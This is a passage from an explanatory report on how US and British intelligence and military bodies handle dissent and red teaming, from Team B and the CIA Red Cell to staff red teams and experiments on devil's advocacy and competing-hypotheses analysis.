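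The group had no evidence that the Soviet navy had deployed a way of detecting submarines without sound. Its members found this lack of evidence hard to understand and suggested that the navy might already have deployed such a system. This reasoning treats missing evidence as a sign of concealment, so further searches that found nothing could not count against the conclusion.

Team B still has defenders. The introduction to a partial reprint of its report in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) attributes errors in US assessments to rivalry between agencies and the habit of viewing each Soviet weapons programme in isolation. The Senate committee also considered outside review legitimate and accepted some of Team B's technical criticisms. It declined to judge whose view of the Soviet Union was correct, and it rejected a newspaper's claim that the challenge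 had turned the estimate around "180 degrees".

Senator Gary Hart, a member of the committee, went further in a separate statement. He called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to force a bleaker estimate and said it had stifled dissent. The armed services, the Defense Department and the State Department could already record disagreement in an estimate and often did. Hart came to believe from the correspondence that some board members wanted to change the conclusions more than they wanted to improve the work.

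The committee recommended that outside reviews continue, with broadly representative members and stricter supervision. This would address the problem with the Pipes group better than a ban on outsiders, because the group's result was determined by choosing members who shared one view, not by their independence. In 2005, a presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction wanted contrarian groups that were "licensed to be troublesome", but warned that such groups should not always take a harder line than the analysts, as Team B had.

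### Review panels and the CIA's Red Cell

In 1977 the CIA's analytic centre set up a Senior Review Panel, originally three people with careers in government, the military and academia. They read major papers before or after publication, acted as devil's advocates and were supposed to suggest alternative conclusions, including worst cases. In 1982 the chairman of the National Intelligence Council, the body that produces estimates for all the agencies, asked the panel whether to use devil's advocacy more systematically. The members called the method's record mixed, but thought it could make analysts look harder at the evidence and make readers more aware of uncertainty. They recommended an experiment on one or two subjects, although Colby's staff had already run three experiments eight years earlier.

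The CIA created a standing unit only after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Within days, George Tenet, then Director of Central Intelligence, had his head of analysis form the Red Cell. According to an account reproduced on the blog Isegoria, he asked it to tell him things that others did not and to make senior officials uncomfortable. Clement writes in an article published by the CIA that most of the staff came from the agency's own analytic directorate. The cell began with terrorism and later covered most regions and subjects, and analysts from other agencies sometimes served a tour there.

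The Red Cell's memos were "intended to provoke thought rather than to provide authoritative assessment". Colby's managers had objected that an alternative view would confuse policymakers, but this objection did not apply to the Red Cell because nobody could mistake its papers for the official view. Because the memos were not authoritative, readers also did not have to accept or rebut them.

In two declassified papers from March 2003, the cell considered what might follow if Saddam Hussein, the Iraqi leader, accepted an offer of exile. The later one is dated 18 March, two days before the invasion and just after President Bush gave Saddam 48 hours to leave. Saddam stayed, so we can't tell how good the advice was. The earlier paper was number 107. If the cell numbered its papers from the start, it was producing about six a month, which left little time for each to persuade its readers.

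Some of the output did not challenge an intelligence conclusion. WikiLeaks published two Red Cell papers in 2010. One examined how other countries would react if they came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism, a question few analysts would have raised unprompted. The other suggested ways to keep French and German voters from turning against the war in Afghanistan, such as having Afghan women appeal to them.

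Neither the CIA nor an outside evaluator appears to have published a study of what the cell's papers changed. Such a study would have to compare estimates from before and after a Red Cell paper and ask the analysts who wrote them whether the paper had influenced them. Even then, it would miss cases where a paper prompted an official to ask a good question in a meeting. The cell has survived longer than most of its predecessors, and it resembles the small, selective unit that managers in 1974 were readiest to accept. The 1974 study's warning about such options therefore applies to it, though no public evidence shows that the warning proved right in this case.

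### The legal duty to consider alternatives

In 2004 Congress made alternative analysis a legal requirement. Under the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, the new Director of National Intelligence, who took over Tenet's role of coordinating all the agencies, must assign someone to ensure that they conduct "red team analysis" of their conclusions "as appropriate". The words "as appropriate" give the director wide discretion. The act does not require analysts who write an estimate to respond to the red team's argument.

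Three years later the director's office issued Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for all analysis. Under one standard in the 2007 version, papers should include alternative analysis where appropriate, and analysts should use structured analytic techniques as far as possible. This made considering alternatives part of the ordinary analyst's job, close to what Colby's managers had wanted. The director's office employs evaluators who grade finished papers against the standards.

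A grader can see that a paper discusses an alternative, but cannot easily tell whether the analysts took it seriously. An analyst who has already settled on a conclusion can satisfy the standard by describing a weak alternative and immediately dismissing it. It takes experiments to test whether the techniques themselves improve judgment.

### The dissents on Iraq's aluminium tubes

A National Intelligence Estimate gives the joint judgment of the US intelligence agencies, and any agency that disagrees can include its own view in the text. No one has to answer the dissent, and readers choose between the two views themselves.

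US intelligence agencies wrote their October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons in about three weeks, shortly before Congress voted on war. Most of them judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, partly because it had tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA believed these were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium.

The Energy Department, whose laboratories employ the government's centrifuge specialists, thought that the tubes were poorly suited to use in centrifuges and probably had nothing to do with a nuclear programme. Iraq already used the same kind of tubes in artillery rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau accepted the specialists' view and added its own reasons, including the very large quantity Iraq wanted and how little it tried to hide the purchases.

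The Energy Department agreed with the majority, on evidence other than the tubes, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's bureau found no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive effort to get nuclear weapons. It also called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa highly dubious, but in a passage far from the main judgments. After the invasion, US inspectors concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. This meant that both departments had been right about the tubes, but only the bureau had been right about the programme.

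Their dissents changed little before the war. The public version of the estimate, released on 4 October 2002, left out the State Department bureau's alternative view. It said that "some" specialists thought the tubes were meant for conventional weapons, without revealing that these included the government's own centrifuge experts. Congress authorised war a week later. In January 2003 President Bush cited the tubes in his State of the Union address without mentioning the dispute. A White House official later told reporters that Bush and his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had not read the estimate's footnotes.

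The estimate's format probably contributed. Its headline judgment rested on what "most agencies" believed, which gives an agency without a centrifuge specialist the same weight as one with a laboratory full of them. A count of agencies also hides who had built centrifuges, which readers needed to know to judge who was likely to be right about the tubes.

No agency objected to the judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which was also wrong. A dissent channel can transmit only doubts that someone already has. An assigned devil's advocate might have been more useful here because no one inside the agencies was arguing against the judgment.

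The State Department's bureau had more success with a different document. In late January 2003 its analysts reviewed a draft of the speech that Secretary of State Colin Powell was to give at the United Nations. They marked 38 claims as weak or unsubstantiated, and the drafters removed or changed 28 of them, according to the Senate intelligence committee's 2004 inquiry. The speech still included the tubes, although Powell acknowledged that experts disagreed about them. Unlike the dissents in the estimate, these objections addressed particular sentences and went to the man who would soon have to say those sentences in public.

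### The State Department's Dissent Channel

Nobody had to answer the Iraq dissents or the Israeli notes of September 2023. The State Department's Dissent Channel is a partial test of what a duty to reply achieves, because diplomats and civil servants have used it since 1971 to object to foreign policy rather than to intelligence conclusions. The American Conservative's *Blinken's Breach of Faith* describes the procedure. The department's director of policy planning passes each message to the secretary and other senior officials, and they must reply within 30 to 60 days. The rules forbid penalties for using the channel, which usually carries about five to ten messages a year.

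Early messages included one attacking the decision not to discipline a US unit over the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and another condemning US support for the Somoza regime in Nicaragua. Few policy reversals can be traced to the channel. But the department keeps the messages confidential, arguing that publication would discourage staff from speaking freely, so outsiders mostly learn of those that someone leaked or archives released years later.

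The dissent message best known for its accuracy came from the US embassy in Kabul in July 2021. It reportedly warned that the Afghan government could fall and urged earlier action. Secretary of State Antony Blinken later told Congress that he had read it and replied. Kabul fell on 15 August, about a month after the message, so even a prompt reply left little time. Officials may take up to 60 days to reply, which suits a dispute over policy towards Nicaragua but is far too slow for a warning about the next few weeks.

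The rule against penalties has also had limits. In January 2017 about 1,000 employees signed a dissent against President Trump's ban on travellers from seven mainly Muslim countries. His press secretary said they should "get with the program" or go. The rules cannot prevent officials from discouraging future signatories with such remarks, and a dissent with 1,000 signatures is hard to keep confidential.

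### The analytic ombudsman

The 2004 act requires the Director of National Intelligence to name someone to hear complaints from analysts in the director's office who believe a manager changed a conclusion for political reasons. The CIA has its own ombudsman for such complaints. The ombudsman can counsel the analyst, look into the complaint and recommend a remedy. Unlike the other channels, the ombudsman examines how people reached a conclusion rather than whether it is right.

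Barry Zulauf, then the ombudsman in the director's office, reported to the Senate in January 2021 on analysis of foreign interference in the 2020 election. He found that officials had presented intelligence on Russia in ways that misrepresented the analysts' views, and that some analysts had been reluctant to put forward conclusions about China that might support policies they disliked. His findings were unusually candid, but they came two months after the election, too late to correct what officials had told the public before the vote.

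### What remains in late 2026

None of the bodies that were active before 2025 is known to have closed, but the conditions in which they work have changed.

| Body | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| CIA Red Cell | No public confirmation that it still works |
| Dissents in national estimates | Still possible, with less CIA involvement in joint papers |
| State Department Dissent Channel | Present level of use unknown |
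| CIA analytic ombudsman | Working, and surveyed analysts in 2026 |
| President's Intelligence Advisory Board | Working, and reviewed hundreds of CIA papers |

Clement described the Red Cell as continuing, but that was before the recent changes. Robert Ovelmen, whom the CIA made co-chief of the unit right after the 2001 attacks, published lessons from it with two co-authors in The Cipher Brief's *Navigating a More Uncertain World* (2026), but this is not evidence that the unit still operates.

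More is known about national estimates. *'Little lily pads'*, a Reuters investigation published by The Straits Times, reports that the CIA stopped co-authoring papers with the National Intelligence Council in 2025, during a feud with Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence. Officials told Reuters that the council slowed its production and that none of its assessments had focused on the war with Iran. The director's office replied that output had stayed close to "historic trendlines", and a CIA spokesperson said that the agency participated fully. In another version of the story, Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*, an official said that the CIA had recently resumed co-authoring some of the papers.

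Agencies that write a joint paper have to find out where they disagree. In 2002 the Energy Department's doubts reached the estimate because its officials had to approve the text or object to it. When each agency writes its own assessment, a policymaker can choose the most agreeable one and may never learn that the others would have objected. Morgan Muir, a former deputy director of national intelligence, compared the separate agencies to lily pads that each reader can choose among.

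Analysts also have new reasons to keep quiet. In May 2025 Gabbard dismissed two leaders of the National Intelligence Council after it rejected the administration's claim that Venezuela's government controlled the Tren de Aragua gang. The Independent's *US diplomats ‘fear’ telling the Trump administration hard truths amid firings* reports that the administration accused them of leaking to the press. In August the administration removed the general who headed the Defense Intelligence Agency, after the agency's preliminary assessment of US strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted the president's account.

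That month Gabbard also revoked the security clearances of 37 current and former officials. Her memo accused them of politicising intelligence but gave no evidence, according to Associated Press reporting cited in The Contrarian's *A Farewell Letter to Tulsi Gabbard*. Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst, writes in Homeland Security Newswire's *What They Want to Hear* that such actions teach officers that silence is the only job security. She had herself been dismissed from the National Security Council staff, so she is not a neutral witness. But the timing of a dismissal is enough to frighten analysts, even if they don't know the true motive.

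The advisory board has returned to the role its forerunner played in 1976. It reviewed hundreds of CIA papers and singled out 19. In February 2026 the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, ordered the agency to withdraw or revise them. The CIA said it was removing bias. A former senior intelligence officer read the three papers the agency released and found no serious flaw in their methods. In The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, the officer warns that the withdrawals may teach analysts which conclusions are acceptable.

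Outside review of old papers could be a useful check, but the board answers to the president, and the papers it targeted included ones on gender roles in extremism and on contraception shortages during the pandemic, subjects on which the administration had strong views. Following the Senate committee's 1978 advice that reviewers be broadly representative would have made the result easier to trust, as would a written reply from the papers' authors.

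The State Department's main loss is people who might dissent. Hansler (2026) reported for CNN, in *As global crises multiply, scores of US diplomats say they have been forced out*, that in May 2026 the department finished dismissing nearly 250 foreign service officers, in cuts that also affected more than 1,000 civil servants. The diplomats' union estimates that about 2,000 foreign service officers left in 2025. The department denies that it has been hollowed out and says that the cuts removed duplication. In August 2025 the union warned members by email that "any statement, verbal or written, can be politicized and used against you". Staff who believe this will not trust a rule against retaliation.

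The post responsible for dissent messages has also been unstable. In late October 2026 the department removed its policy planning chief, Jeremy Lewin, after colleagues criticised him for overstepping his role, according to Hindustan Times' *State Department legal adviser latest among high-level departures*. His removal had no reported connection with the Dissent Channel, but whoever holds the post must pass on each message and make sure it gets an answer.

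The ombudsman's annual survey is the closest thing to a measure of how free CIA analysts feel to disagree. In the 2026 survey, markedly more analysts than before said that political pressure was affecting the objectivity of assessments, according to a July report by Al Jazeera based on Shane Harris's article in The Atlantic. Most respondents were still satisfied with their immediate managers and said those managers continued to protect independent analysis. The CIA maintains that its analysis remains independent. It has not published the results, but its congressional oversight committees receive them and can ask how the agency plans to respond.

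## What do red teams in US and British military staffs do?

A staff red team challenges its own side's plan, whereas the dissent bodies described so far mostly challenge judgments about other countries. The team typically has fewer than a dozen people, works inside a headquarters, answers to the commander, and examines a plan while the planners are still writing it. If the plan relies on an allied force to hold a town, for example, the red team asks what happens if that force runs away.

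### The school at Fort Leavenworth

The US Army began training people for red team work after it invaded Iraq in 2003. Lieutenant General William Wallace, who led the Army's V Corps in the invasion, said at the time that the enemy was a bit different from the one his staff had war-gamed against. *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* (Gerber, 2026) recounts that American planners had also overestimated Iraq's security forces and underestimated sectarian violence. According to Coffee or Die Magazine, a Pentagon team that studied the lessons of Iraq and Afghanistan blamed groupthink and rigid preconceptions.

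The Army responded by founding the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. Accounts of its founding give dates from 2004 to 2006. The U.S. Army (2014) described the school's mandate as helping students "escape the influence of Western military thought". It belonged to the Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC), which Wallace went on to lead. A TRADOC paper with a foreword by him assured headquarters that red teams would not replace or duplicate their existing staffs.

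Students first kept a daily journal of their reactions and took turns telling the group their life stories, on the theory that officers who don't know their own biases will bring them to every plan they judge. They then learned to use the nearly 50 techniques in the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies' *Red Team Handbook*, which is not official doctrine.

Many of the techniques keep rank from influencing how ideas are judged. In one, everyone in the room writes an unsigned card answering a question, such as what the biggest threat to a strategy is. The cards change hands for five rounds, and in each round the holder scores the idea from 1 to 5 without looking at earlier scores. The group then discusses the cards with the highest totals out of 25. A lieutenant's objection therefore gets the same consideration as a colonel's, unlike Lieutenant Siman-Tov's warning in 1973.

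### Where the graduates worked

Graduates received the code 7J in their personnel records, and the Army also attaches this code to posts that call for a trained red team member. An earlier edition of the handbook, quoted by OODA Loop, placed red teams in the intelligence centres of the combatant commands (the headquarters that run US operations in each region), on the Army and Navy staffs in Washington, and in Army headquarters down to the brigade.

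The Army's top headquarters had its own red team, the Army Directed Studies Office, which five Marine officers joined in 2008. The Army closed the office in 2011. General James Amos, the head of the Marine Corps, then made the Marines who had worked there his personal red team, according to *Don't box in the red team* (Armed Forces Journal, 2012) by Lieutenant Colonel Brendan Mulvaney, who directed that team.

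In May 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued *Command Red Team*, a non-binding doctrine note for all the services. The Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations* quotes its main condition, that red teams be "organizationally, physically, and intellectually separate" from the intelligence staff. Even when both examine the same problem, different people should approve their papers, so that pressures on the analysts do not also shape the red team's work.

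Practice has been nearly the opposite. Red teams were already in intelligence centres before the note, and Oren (2026), in *Maximize Your Returns*, reports that they are still mostly in intelligence sections, whose members typically have no red team training. A red team there can still criticise the operations staff, but it is badly placed to tell the commander that the intelligence is wrong.

### Britain's guide and the Iraq Inquiry

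Britain's first guide to red teaming appeared in February 2010, according to the publication page of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2010). The second edition, from January 2013, assumed that commanders would use an independent team. NATO based its own method, "alternative analysis", largely on the British guide.

The third edition, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021), changed direction by promoting a "red team mindset", in which ordinary staff apply quick techniques to their own work every day. The ministry reasoned that separate teams take time to form, use scarce staff and may be too slow for fast-moving events.

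The same edition cites the 2016 report of the Iraq Inquiry, chaired by Sir John Chilcot. The ministry highlighted its findings that the case for war was deficient, certainty about Iraq's weapons was unjustified, peaceful options had not been exhausted, and preparation and planning were "wholly inadequate". The ministry saw "a strong argument" that red teaming could have led to better analysis and a better outcome. This is plausible for the planning, which officers in a headquarters could have challenged. It is much less plausible for the decision to go to war, because a red team on a military staff would have reported to a commander, not the cabinet.

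The ministry's advice is also hard to reconcile with the shift to treating red teaming as a mindset. The ministry warns that it is difficult to argue against one's own plan, and it prefers a devil's advocate who had little to do with writing the plan. It adds that a token challenge can be worse than none, because people trust a plan more once it seems to have been tested. A staff that checks its own work under time pressure runs this risk.

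Separate red teams did survive at the ministry itself. Its Office for Net Assessment and Challenge (SONAC) ran almost 40 formal red team exercises in two and a half years, including some done quickly on Ukraine, according to Modern Civil Service's *Skills wargaming and red teaming how the MOD is challenging defence thinking* (2023). Staff across defence can also send it papers that challenge current thinking, which makes it partly a dissent channel. The number of exercises shows that people ask for them, but not what they changed.

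### Three techniques on one plan

Suppose a division has to capture a town of 40,000 people on the far bank of a river. Its staff plans to warn the residents by text message six hours ahead, shell enemy positions on the edge of the town, cross the only bridge before dawn, and hand the town to an allied militia within three days.

**Outside-in thinking** comes early, before the planners have become attached to the details. The British version runs as follows:

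1. The team sums up the plan as briefly as it can.
2. It writes down six headings: political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental.
3. Under each heading, members list outside conditions that could affect the plan or that the plan could affect. Everyone speaks once before anyone speaks twice, and senior people speak last.
4. The team picks the few items that deserve more work.

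Here a team member notes under "political" that the neighbouring country has closed its border, so residents who flee can only go west, over the same bridge the division needs. Under "technological", a team member notes that the town's phone network fails most nights. The team picks these two points and drops a dozen others.

In **an assumptions review**, the team marks the assumptions stated in the written plan, such as that the militia can hold the town. It then looks for unstated ones, often signaled by words like "typically", "generally" and "experience has shown". For each assumption, the team asks how confident the planners are and on what evidence, whether it was once true but no longer is, what would make it false, and how the plan would then have to change. The team then rates each assumption as supported, caveated or unsupported.

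| Assumption | Evidence | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge can carry tanks | Engineers surveyed it last week | Supported |
| The militia can hold the town | It has held two smaller towns for a month | Caveated |
| Residents typically leave within hours of a warning | Two villages did so last summer, with open roads and working phones | Unsupported |

In the Fort Leavenworth version of this exercise, the key assumptions check, the team also draws lines between assumptions that depend on one another and starts with the one that has the most lines. In this plan, that is the departure of the residents, because both a clear bridge and the expectation that shelling the edge of the town will kill few civilians depend on it.

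**A premortem** takes place once the plan is complete, ideally just before the staff war-games it. The team members assume that the plan has already failed and explain why. Each member works alone to write down reasons, then they read them out in turn while nobody comments, even with a facial expression. In the British method, they then trace each cause back to a decision the planners made.

In this case the failure is that the division is still on the near bank on the third day and its superiors call off the attack. The column could not cross because abandoned cars blocked the bridge. The cars were there because thousands of people fled at once when the shelling started, since the text messages had never reached them. The chain of causes ends with the staff's decision to give six hours' warning by phone. The staff could warn people earlier and by other means, and could warn several towns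 at once to hide which one it means to attack. These changes would still sacrifice some surprise, so the commander has to decide whether to make them.

This invented example is simpler than a real exercise. A real staff would fill several whiteboards and argue about which entries mattered, and the British handbook allows several hours for the more formal techniques. None of the three exercises would show whether a particular house on the edge of the town was an enemy position.

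### What became of the findings

The most specific account of a staff red team's results comes from Gerber, a RAND researcher. Gerber served in 2012 and 2013 on the red team at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East. At the time, the command's plans assumed that Afghan forces would keep the Taliban from power after NATO's combat mission ended, and that the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, would soon fall. The red team disputed both assumptions.

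The team proved right about Syria, where Assad stayed in power until December 2024. The result is less clear for Afghanistan. The Afghan forces did collapse, but in 2021, more than six years after the NATO mission ended, so a planner in 2013 could fairly have said that the assumption held for his planning period.

The planners accepted that the red team's alternatives were possible but didn't change their formal plans. Gerber attributes this to procedure, saying that nobody could start a contingency plan without an explicit order, nobody had a reason to complicate a difficult job, and nobody had to show the alternatives to decision-makers. She is recalling her own team's work more than a decade later, and people tend to remember the warnings that came true. Still, her explanation also fits the Israeli notes of September 2023, which nobody had to answer.

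Other evidence is weaker. Oren, an Army officer who wants red teams in units as small as the battalion, cites a retired general who credited red team analysis with helping the 1989 invasion of Panama. Oren also credits it with helping the deception before the 1944 Normandy landings. Both operations took place long before the Army had trained red teams. They show that it is useful to work out how an enemy sees things, which good planners can do without a separate team.

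Oren also quotes a definition of red teaming from Micah Zenko's book *Red Team* (2015) that covers simulations, vulnerability probes and alternative analysis. Staff red teams mainly do alternative analysis. Praise for red teaming often rests on the other two, such as mock attacks on a computer network, where everyone can see whether the attackers got in. Challenging a plan's assumptions seldom produces such a clear result, and no one has published a count of how often it led a US or British staff to change a plan.

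### Target lists

There is no public record of a staff red team reviewing a target list. Mulvaney's list of suitable subjects for red teams, in Armed Forces Journal, includes policies, plans, tactics and whether a headquarters' daily meetings help the commander or just give staff "face time", but not targets. The Fort Leavenworth handbook comes closest, with an exercise on how two sides see themselves and each other that includes the question of how each defines "legitimate targets". Classified reviews may exist, and separate red teams have occasionally examined a single target.

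The gap is understandable because other parts of the staff already handle vetting and validation, and red teams were told not to duplicate their work. A technique that takes hours also suits one plan better than hundreds of targets. But a red team can affect a target list without reviewing individual target folders. If the division in the example accepts that most residents will still be at home, its estimate of civilian harm changes for every target in the town.

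### Dependence on the commander

A staff red team works on the question its sponsor gives it. The UK Ministry of Defence says the sponsor also sets the limits of the task, grants the necessary authority and should be ready to act on the findings. The ministry lists as one drawback that an unscrupulous sponsor can use the team for "hatchet jobs" on other people's work. Such a sponsor can also keep the team from examining an idea he favours.

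Mulvaney thought a red team's value came from its independence, its direct access to the commander and the commander's trust. It is hard to keep all three. A red team that repeatedly embarrasses the commander may lose its access, but if it chooses safer subjects to protect that access, it gives up its independence.

Gerber proposes requiring red teams to present their findings to the commander and planners to record why they set a finding aside. She takes the idea from the 2015 revision of the intelligence agencies' analytic standards. A written reason would not help much, though, if the commander reading it is the one who wanted the plan.

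Commanders and service chiefs can also abolish their critics. In October 2020 it emerged that the Army was moving the Fort Leavenworth school's $2.5 million budget elsewhere. That month, Coffee or Die Magazine noted, the Pentagon awarded up to $20 million a year for a university consortium on hypersonic weapons. The school closed in 2021 and nothing replaced it.

Many combatant commands have since dropped their standing red teams but kept "red cells", which play the enemy in war games. (The CIA's Red Cell had a broader job.) A war game tests a plan against an opponent's moves, so a plan can do well in one even if it rests on a false belief about an ally. The commands have kept the kind of challenge that is easier to accept, since a red cell criticises a plan only by trying to beat it.

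The Army kept some red team posts after the school closed. According to Oren, its personnel system listed 235 positions with the red team code on 5 September 2024, across the active Army, the National Guard and the Reserve. The Army's main planning manual, which is more than 400 pages long, mentions red teaming ten times, while the Marine Corps equivalent mentions it 61 times. Special operations forces and some cyber units still get instruction, but conventional Army officers no longer get it in their regular schooling, so fewer people are qualified for those posts as earlier graduates retire.

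## What do experiments show about assigned dissent?

Experiments test whether devil's advocates and red teams improve conclusions more directly than a count of the official conclusions they changed. Even a full count would not show whether the changes were improvements. In the experiments, researchers give similar people the same problem, randomly assign some a devil's advocate or a written technique, and compare their answers with those of people who worked without either. Most of these experiments used students, managers or people recruited online. A few tested intelligence analysts, and since 2024 researchers have also tried language models as devil's advocates.

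### Business exercises

Management researchers mostly compared three ways for a group to decide. In a consensus group, members talk until they agree. In devil's advocacy, someone criticises the proposed plan without having to offer another. In dialectical inquiry, some members draw up a rival plan from opposite assumptions, and the group debates both plans.

*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) compared the three methods in groups of fast-rising middle managers. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry made significantly better strategic decisions than consensus groups, and neither of these two methods did better than the other. Members of these groups also reported rethinking their own assumptions more than members of consensus groups did, but they were less willing to accept their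 group's decisions. With practice, groups made better decisions in less time, and their members reacted more favourably to the method they used.

The practice effect favors a standing dissent body or regular training over occasional exercises. The lower acceptance may explain why such bodies are unpopular even when they help. A manager who has heard an hour of objections knows more about what could go wrong and is less comfortable with the plan.

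Other experiments also found that structured conflict helps, but they differ on which kind works best. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), business students and experienced managers ran a simulated company. Dialectical inquiry put them in a better long-term position than either devil's advocacy or consensus, and they were also most satisfied with it. The players had to choose a next move, so a rival plan may have been more useful to them than criticism alone. Similarly, an officer deciding whether a building is a weapons store can more easily check "it could be a bakery, and here is what we'd expect to see if it were" than "the evidence is thin".

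In 1990 Charles Schwenk pooled the earlier experiments in a meta-analysis. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that both methods improved on unchallenged expert advice in past research. The evidence that an assigned critic is better than no critic is therefore fairly good, at least for business problems. But a strategic plan has no single correct answer, so "better" in these studies probably depends a good deal on how the researchers rated the plans.

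### Role-players and real dissenters

The business experiments do not show how an assigned critic compares with someone who actually disagrees. De Dreu and Weingart cite a 2002 experiment in which teams made better decisions when their members had disagreed before the discussion, which suggests that real disagreement helps too. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared real and assigned dissent directly.

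In one experiment, she and her colleagues gave some participants a sincere dissenter and others a devil's advocate whose real opinion they did not know. People who heard the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for the view they already held. The researchers wondered whether it would help if listeners knew what the advocate believed, and Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested this with three kinds of devil's advocate:

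- one whose real opinion nobody knew;
- one who, as everyone knew, agreed with the majority and was arguing the opposite on instruction;
- one who, as everyone knew, believed the case the experimenter had asked her to argue.

The researchers compared the number and quality of the solutions participants produced. The sincere dissenter did better than all three devil's advocates. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), Nemeth writes that most people would have expected the advocate who believed her case to be as effective as a real dissenter, but that advocate was less effective.

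When listeners know that a dissenter is playing a role, her objection could harden the majority's view in several ways. It is not evidence that anyone informed has doubts, just as readers could attribute the Israeli office's warnings to its job. Listeners may also treat the objection as a debating exercise and think up replies, each of which gives them another reason for their original view. Once they have answered her, they may feel that they have tested the plan. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Artner, Girven and Bruce, noted that academic studies had in some cases found more confidence in the preferred hypothesis after devil's advocacy.

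None of this fully explains why the advocate who believed her case also fell short, since listeners knew that her doubts were real. Perhaps a dissenter who speaks up unasked shows how strongly she holds her view, because she risks annoying the group. An assigned advocate doesn't take that risk.

If this is right, a headquarters with a real doubter on its staff would be unwise to appoint that person devil's advocate, because colleagues would then treat sincere objections as part of the role. It would do better to let the doubter object in their own name and protect them afterwards. An assigned advocate is more useful when nobody objects.

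The 2001 experiment measured the ideas that groups produced, however, and a group can produce many good ideas and still be wrong about a fact. Sincere dissent may have a smaller advantage over assigned dissent when the question is whether a particular man belongs to a rocket unit and the answer depends on a few records that either kind of critic could point to.

### Structured techniques tested on analysts

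US law and the intelligence agencies' own standards encourage structured analytic techniques. But when Artner and colleagues interviewed managers and analysts in 2014, they found no agency that routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of analysis. In a survey of 80 analysts at one agency, one in three said they never used the techniques.

Researchers have paid most attention to the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, then marks how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. The analyst then chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it, however much evidence supports the others. This rule is supposed to stop analysts from collecting support for an explanation they already favour.

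Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the technique (ACH) on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had an average of 14 months in the job. A randomly chosen half received half a day of training and then had to use ACH, while the other half worked as they liked. Everyone had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew what share of the population each tribe made up, from 5 to 45 percent, and how common each of 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, was in each tribe. The right answer was the most probable tribe, which had a 46 percent chance.

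| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 pieces of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well each piece distinguished the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested whether the conclusion would survive changed assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the size of each tribe | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The trained analysts looked more thorough in most ways a supervisor could check, but they were no more accurate. They also neglected the size of the tribes, because ACH has no step for considering it. The same omission would be serious in targeting, because civilians usually far outnumber fighters.

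The analysts also estimated a probability for each tribe, and the researchers published these results separately. The average error was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without, compared with 33 for random numbers. The difference between the two groups could easily be chance. In both groups the four probabilities added up to far more than 100 percent, and adjusting them to add up to 100 cut the average error by about a third. The adjustment required no training and left the two groups about equally accurate.

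With 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real gain or loss of 20 percentage points in how often analysts chose the right tribe. Only five of the 25 analysts trained in ACH counted just the evidence against each tribe, as the technique requires, and only one applied the scoring scale consistently. The experiment therefore tested ACH as new analysts use it after half a day's training. Better training might help, but half a day is realistic for a busy agency.

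Earlier tests gave mixed results, and most were even smaller. In an experiment with 24 people, ACH reduced confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already thinks) among those without analytic experience but not among those with it, partly because the experienced people started out less biased. According to Artner and colleagues, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one of two experiments on analysts at US military intelligence centres and had little effect in the other. They also cite two experiments in which writing scenarios made predictions less accurate, although agencies use scenarios more to prepare policymakers for several outcomes than to predict one.

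Artner and colleagues also read 63 papers by the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Intelligence Council, most of them from 2013 and July 2014. About 18 showed some use of a structured technique. These papers generally covered a wider range of outcomes than the others, which tended to assume that current trends would continue. One CIA paper listed four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment, with the evidence for and against each. The reviewers thought it was effective and that a crucial assumption in another paper deserved the same treatment.

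This is modest evidence for the key assumptions check, since the reviewers judged the papers' quality without measuring whether they turned out to be right. The analysts who chose to use a technique may also have been more careful already. But ACH's poor results should not count heavily against the key assumptions check, because it does not use a scoring rule that ignores supporting evidence, as ACH does.

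### Language models that argue against AI advice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance on AI as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A devil's advocate that only makes people more suspicious reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance.

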